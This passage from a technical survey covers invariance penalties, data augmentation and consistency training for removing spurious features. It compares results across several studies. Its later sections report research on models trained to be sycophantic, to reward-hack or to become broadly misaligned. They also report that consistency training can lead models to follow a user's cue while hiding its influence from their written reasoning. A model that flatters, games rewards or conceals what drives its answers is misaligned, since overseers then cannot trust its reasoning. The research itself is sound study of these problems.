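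The best weight for each value is its probability in the training data, given the core content of the input. In this example the weights are 0.77 and 0.23, which recover 0.80. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to the text of each copy, but the estimate is reliable only when those probabilities reflect the classifier's training data. They therefore run checks that need no labels, and use equal weights if the checks fail.

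They tested the method on six language models and two tasks. One task was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, with the user's opinion of the solution as the spurious feature. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the spurious feature. They fine-tuned the models on data in which the spurious feature was strongly linked to the label, then reversed that link in the test data. For reference, they also fine-tuned the models on balanced data, in which the feature did not predict the label. The table shows the average AUC.

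| Method | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal-weight average over edits | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

On occupations, averaging did as well as retraining on balanced data. It did worse on mathematics, even though a program made the edits there, which made the predictions exactly invariant. Averaging can use only what the model has learned about the core feature, and fine-tuning with a strong shortcut had probably taught the model less about that feature. However, when the fine-tuning also trained the models to predict the input text, averaging scored 0.700 on mathematics and retraining on balanced data scored 0.688.

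For every prediction, averaging takes one query to the model for each value of the feature. The mathematics task needed three, because the user could approve, disapprove or be unsure. Covering a second feature with two values would take six. The biographies also needed a separate language model to rewrite them. Deleting the user's opinion takes only one query, but on the mathematics task it scored 0.662, slightly below averaging over all three opinions.

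## What an invariance penalty can cost

A model that gives every input the same output has a penalty of zero, so its total loss is just its ordinary loss, however large λ is. On the coloured digits, where shape predicts the label 75% of the time, the best constant predictor gives both labels a probability of 0.5 and has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. A model that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.562, and its penalty is also zero because it ignores colour. Its total loss is therefore 0.131 lower than the constant predictor's at every λ.

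This protection works only if an accurate invariant model exists and training finds it. If the edits damage the core feature, an accurate model will respond differently to some originals and their copies, and above some λ a constant predictor will have a lower total loss. Even with perfect edits, training can collapse if the penalty dominates before the network has learned the task, as it did when Huang and colleagues tested the plain difference between losses. In Veitch and colleagues' work on natural language inference, the model collapsed at high strengths of their group-based penalty, giving every sentence pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero. Partial collapse is harder to notice. The fine-tuned MMAudio model also responded less to reversed videos, although motion should affect the sound.

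Training with data augmentation alone carries little risk of the model collapsing to a constant output, because a constant output has no advantage under the ordinary loss unless the edits have destroyed nearly all the information about the label.

### Losing core features along with the shortcut

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies penalties on weight size, which need no edited copies. Its linear model predicts the label from known core features C, unidentified core features U, and spurious features S. Such a penalty cannot distinguish U from S, so it can suppress U or even increase the model's reliance on S.

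The outcome depends on how S relates to the core features. In the simplest case there is one feature of each kind, and in training S = δ_c C + δ_u U. One unit of weight on S then has the same effect as δ_c units on C and δ_u units on U. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. If it covers all three weights and both δs are positive, it removes S only when δ_c + δ_u is at most 1. Suppose the correct rule is C + U and both δs are 0.8. A weight of 1.25 on S alone fits the training data perfectly with a penalty of 1.25, while the correct weights have a penalty of 2, so the model keeps S and drops both core features.

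An L2 penalty instead sums the squares of the weights, which favours spreading weight across features. With both δs at 0.5, it gives C, U and S a weight of 0.667 each, while the correct weights are 1, 1 and 0. Hong and colleagues proved that L2 never increases the reliance on S, but with positive coefficients it never removes S completely.

A variant called causal effect regularisation penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label. It removes the shortcut if the estimate is close to zero for S and accurate for the other features. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, it was the only method that worked when S correlated with U or directly with the label. But they had set the effect to 0.001 for S and 1 for the other features, which effectively identified the spurious feature in advance.

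These findings do not apply to pair-based penalties, which suppress a core feature only when the edit alters it. In the earlier linear example, a larger λ even increased the weight on the core feature. Edits that alter a core feature also cause problems for augmentation.

Removing a spurious feature can itself reduce accuracy, even when the core features determine the label exactly, as *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows. Suppose the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. A model without s gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ no weight. With s, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which happen to give the right answer for every input. This advantage lasts only while s keeps its relation to the core features. Augmentation can reduce accuracy in the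 same way, since the effect doesn't depend on how the developer removed s.

Augmentation can also lower accuracy on clean images. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that this happened when networks overfitted to random noise added outside the main object in a photograph. Leaving the noise out of randomly chosen training batches gave a better balance.

### Film reviews with actors' names

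In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured how the downside of an invariance penalty changes with its weight, λ. They used invariant risk minimisation, a group-based penalty, to train sentiment classifiers on film reviews. In 5% of the reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones every time in one half of the training data and 85% of the time in the other. A pretrained language model, which they left unchanged, turned each review into numbers, and they trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

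The test used three versions of each review: the original, one with the actor who matched its sentiment, and one with the actor who contradicted it. The table shows accuracy over all three versions and the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original to the contradicting version.

| Training | Accuracy | Fall, negative reviews | Fall, positive reviews | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
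| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| λ = 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

Every λ made the classifier less sensitive to the names, but only 10 and 25 preserved its accuracy. At λ = 100, the response to Sandler's name reversed for positive reviews, and inserting it made the classifier more likely to call them positive. The average fall looks best at this λ only because the changes in the two classes partly cancel. The average absolute change was 6.3 points at λ = 75 and 10.0 at λ = 100, so raising λ from 75 to 100 made the classifier more sensitive as well as less accurate. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may associate the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so one λ suppresses the two responses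 at different rates.

A penalty on name-swapped pairs would not favour this reversal, because it grows with any difference in output, in either direction. Full randomisation wouldn't favour the reversal either.

In nine other experiments with artificial shortcuts, the same penalty also lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. Any remedy that works, including augmentation, gives up the accuracy that the shortcut supplied.

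### Choosing which outputs to compare

The group-based penalty that Veitch and colleagues proposed requires choosing whether to compare outputs across all the data or within each label, a choice that is unnecessary with pairs. The right choice depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

In a film review, the writer's opinion is the label and causes the words, so an invariance penalty should compare groups only within each label. In one of Veitch and colleagues' tests of this kind, the nuisance value matched the label only 30% of the time, so about 30% of one group and 70% of the other had a positive label. A perfect classifier would reproduce that difference. A penalty that compared the whole groups would penalize the classifier for it, while a comparison within each label would not.

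The causal direction is reversed when the model predicts whether readers will find a review helpful, because the text influences their votes. Suppose the nuisance feature is the review's sentiment, and that book reviews are both more positive and more likely to get helpful votes, whatever their quality. Among reviews voted helpful, the positive ones needed less quality to get those votes. A model that scores reviews only on quality will therefore give them lower scores on average, and a penalty that compares scores within each label would penalise it even though it doesn't use sentiment. Here the penalty should compare all positive reviews with all negative ones, regardless of label. If the link between sentiment and helpfulness comes instead from how the examples were selected, the penalty should compare within labels, provided the association is purely spurious.

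In a test on reviews with an artificial nuisance feature, the correct penalty reduced flips to 1.4%. The wrong penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best, and at high strengths it also lowered accuracy. On real product reviews where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

Pair-based penalties and augmentation both compare an input with an edited version of itself, so neither needs this choice. But they share another drawback, which Veitch and colleagues identify. A counterfactually invariant model must ignore everything the nuisance feature affects, including parts of the input that would help in every setting. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write more detailed reviews, and readers may find the detail useful. If editing a review to make it less enthusiastic also removes the detail, both methods train the model to ignore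 detail.

### How penalties remove features as they strengthen

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why group-based penalties with similar aims behave differently as λ grows. They borrow from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how magnetism vanishes at a critical temperature. In their simplest model, a feature's influence on the output is β = wθ, the product of one weight in each of two layers. Some penalties are quadratic and grow with w². Others are quartic and grow with w²θ², which is β². After training with weight decay of strength μ, the influence is

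|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here a is how strongly the feature predicts the label, m is the curvature of the loss, γ is how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments, and λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of the quadratic and quartic penalties.

Suppose μ = 0.1 and m = 1, the shortcut has a = 0.8 and γ = 1, and the core feature has a = 0.5 and γ = 0.05. Applying the formula to each feature separately gives these influences.

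| Penalty | Shortcut | Core feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Quadratic, λ₂ = 10 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Quadratic, λ₂ = 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Quartic, λ₄ = 10 | 0.064 | 0.267 |
| Quartic, λ₄ = 50 | 0.014 | 0.114 |

The quadratic penalty removes the shortcut completely once λ₂ reaches 6.3, and the core feature once λ₂ reaches 48. Between these values, the model uses only the core feature, but relies on it less than before. The quartic penalty shrinks both features but never completely removes either.

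Wang and colleagues classify penalties that match the average features of each environment as quadratic, and Fishr as quartic. Invariant risk minimisation is mainly quartic, but its higher-order terms can produce sudden drops at large λ. In their simulations, the penalties damaged core features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences in small samples make core features look unstable. The same broad patterns appeared in deeper networks.

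They did not study counterfactual pairs, but the formula suggests how a pair-based penalty would behave. A core feature that the edits don't change has γ = 0, so the penalty doesn't weaken it at any λ. A penalty on the squared difference between outputs is quartic, which is consistent with the linear example, where a small remainder was left at every finite λ. A penalty on the layer between w and θ is quadratic and could remove the shortcut completely, at λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ. That threshold grows without limit as weight decay gets weaker, because the next layer can then amplify any remaining difference. This may be why Xu and colleagues' penalties on early layers left a usable trace of the nuisance feature.

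Augmentation lowers a instead, and full randomisation reduces it to zero.

### When the data do not identify the core feature

A group-based penalty relies on the shortcut behaving differently in different environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculated how much data this takes in a linear model. With d features in total, k of them core, and E environments, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

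k(d − k) / (E · Δ²)

where Δ measures how much the spurious features' relation to the label differs between environments. Halving Δ quadruples the data required. If Δ is zero, no amount of data is enough, because nothing distinguishes the core features from the spurious ones. The formula also assumes that the environments vary every spurious feature in enough different ways.

With 500 coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 72.0% on new data, against 82.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 digits, the scores were 91.0% and 93.0%. The greyscale network was trained without colour, so the gap is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost when a model has to learn from groups which feature is irrelevant.

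Exact counterfactual pairs avoid this requirement, whether the developer uses them for a penalty or for augmentation. Each pair shows what the model should ignore, but the developer must still identify the feature and make good edits.

Zhou and colleagues also proved that, if a certain pattern-finding problem is as hard as they assume, there are problems where the data are sufficient to identify the core feature but no fast algorithm can find it. Pairs would probably not help there. The spurious feature that varies between environments is a single number in their construction and would be easy to edit, but the core feature is hard to find among many irrelevant ones. Removing the shortcut by any method would leave a model with little to replace it.

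### Cues that are sometimes right

In consistency training for language models, the nuisance feature is often a user's suggested answer. Such suggestions are sometimes correct, so a model that ignores them all loses some correct answers. Gupta and colleagues measured this loss on questions that the model answered wrongly without a suggestion. They suggested the correct answer in one version of each question and a different wrong answer in another. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both much less often. Across the four training methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

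Every method's objective is lowest when the model ignores the cue. The training data strengthened the tendency to ignore it, because the cue was wrong in 80% of the questions. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers, the method closest to augmentation, did no less harm than the activation and attention penalties.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to make that fine-tuning selective. In one version, they shifted the target answers towards the cue, as if it were right with a fixed probability. In another, they used the correct answers to decide which targets to keep or change. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct cues but removed less of the influence of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a different approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with cues that were right half the time. Those models still did well when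 the cue was right.

A suggestion that carries real evidence is only partly a nuisance feature. This drawback arises because the penalty pushes the model to be invariant to the suggestion when it should weigh the evidence.

### Making existing faults consistent

Consistency training often takes its targets from the model itself, and those targets may be bad. Africa and Mani tested this on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The faults were sycophancy, reward hacking, reliance on a spurious word in restaurant reviews, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice becomes harmful more broadly. They applied seven kinds of consistency training and compared each model before and after.

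All seven methods made sycophancy worse more often than better, improving it in only 12% to 42% of runs. The best methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. The effect on spurious correlations was close to neutral. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary between samples and strengthens stable ones.

Some of the methods sample several answers and train on the highest-scoring one, such as the one the model is most confident in. Africa and Mani proved that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. For example, if 30% of answers are faulty and the method picks the best of three, it picks a faulty one 66% of the time when faulty answers always score higher, and 3% of the time when they always score lower. In practice, selection explained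 only part of the results. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without selection accounted for much of the improvement in the less stable faults.

Only two of the seven methods, fine-tuning on the model's own clean answers and the activation penalty, use counterfactual pairs. Both train the model to copy whatever it does on the clean prompt, so fine-tuning, the method closer to augmentation, has this weakness too. L_pen is safer because it also fits labels from outside the model. Correct labels raise the loss of a model that is consistently wrong, as they do in ordinary augmentation.

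### Following a cue without mentioning it

When a model mentions the user's suggestion in its reasoning, it helps people notice that the suggestion influenced the answer. Fine-tuning on clean answers discourages such mentions because clean answers contain none. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* reports that models trained this way mentioned the suggestion less often even on questions where it had changed their answer, so the training hid some of the influence that remained.

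Rate matching avoids comparing whole responses. For each question, the researchers sample 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it. Let p be the share of cued answers that follow the cue, and p₀ the share of uncued answers that choose the same option. Each cued answer earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what the explanation says.

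The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on one kind of cue, then tested them on that kind and five others. Fine-tuning reduced cue-following more than rate matching did on the trained kind. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama, and rate matching did better with the OpenAI model. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of those five kinds, but it did reduce the OpenAI model's mentions of the trained kind. Rewarding only the final answer therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the pressure to hide a cue.

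The method closest to augmentation has this drawback, which the method closest to an output penalty mostly avoids. Matching internal activations would also constrain what a model says about the cue, though the researchers did not test this. Rate matching takes a lot of computation. It required more than 16,000 sampled answers for 64 training questions, whereas fine-tuning used about 2,000 questions with one target answer each, plus about 2,000 general instructions.

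### Choosing λ

Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data usually leads to choosing no penalty, because those data contain the same correlation as the training data. In the linear example, raising λ from 0 to 10 increases the error on unedited inputs from 0.594 to 0.979, although it lowers the error once the spurious feature no longer tracks the label.

Grunenwald and colleagues therefore chose λ for their artificial shortcuts by accuracy on data in which the shortcut was reversed. They tried 50, 75, 100 and 125 and chose 100, which was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 settings. For another task, biographies with gender as the shortcut, they used 1,000, while 10 gave the highest accuracy on the film reviews. When a quarter of the reviews had an inserted name, the best values were 25 and 50. Developers who lack data with a different correlation cannot repeat this search, and those who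 have such data could also train on some of it.

A developer using counterfactual pairs can make suitable validation data by randomising the nuisance feature in held-out labelled examples. If the edits are accurate, the developer can reasonably choose the λ with the lowest ordinary loss on those copies. Making the copies with a separate editor, as Xing and colleagues did in their X-ray audit, reduces the risk of choosing a λ that suits only one editor's mistakes.

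The validation data also have to include cases where ignoring the feature would be a mistake. Gupta and colleagues chose each method's learning rate using a score that combined resistance to wrong cues and accuracy without cues. They point out that following a correct cue never raises this score, so the score could not reflect the loss they later measured.

Under Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's rule, λ = √ξ, a developer guesses how far the nuisance feature will shift instead of searching for λ. Augmentation with full randomisation doesn't require choosing λ, but a developer who keeps the original examples must still decide how many copies to add, and tuning that number on ordinary validation data would favour adding none.
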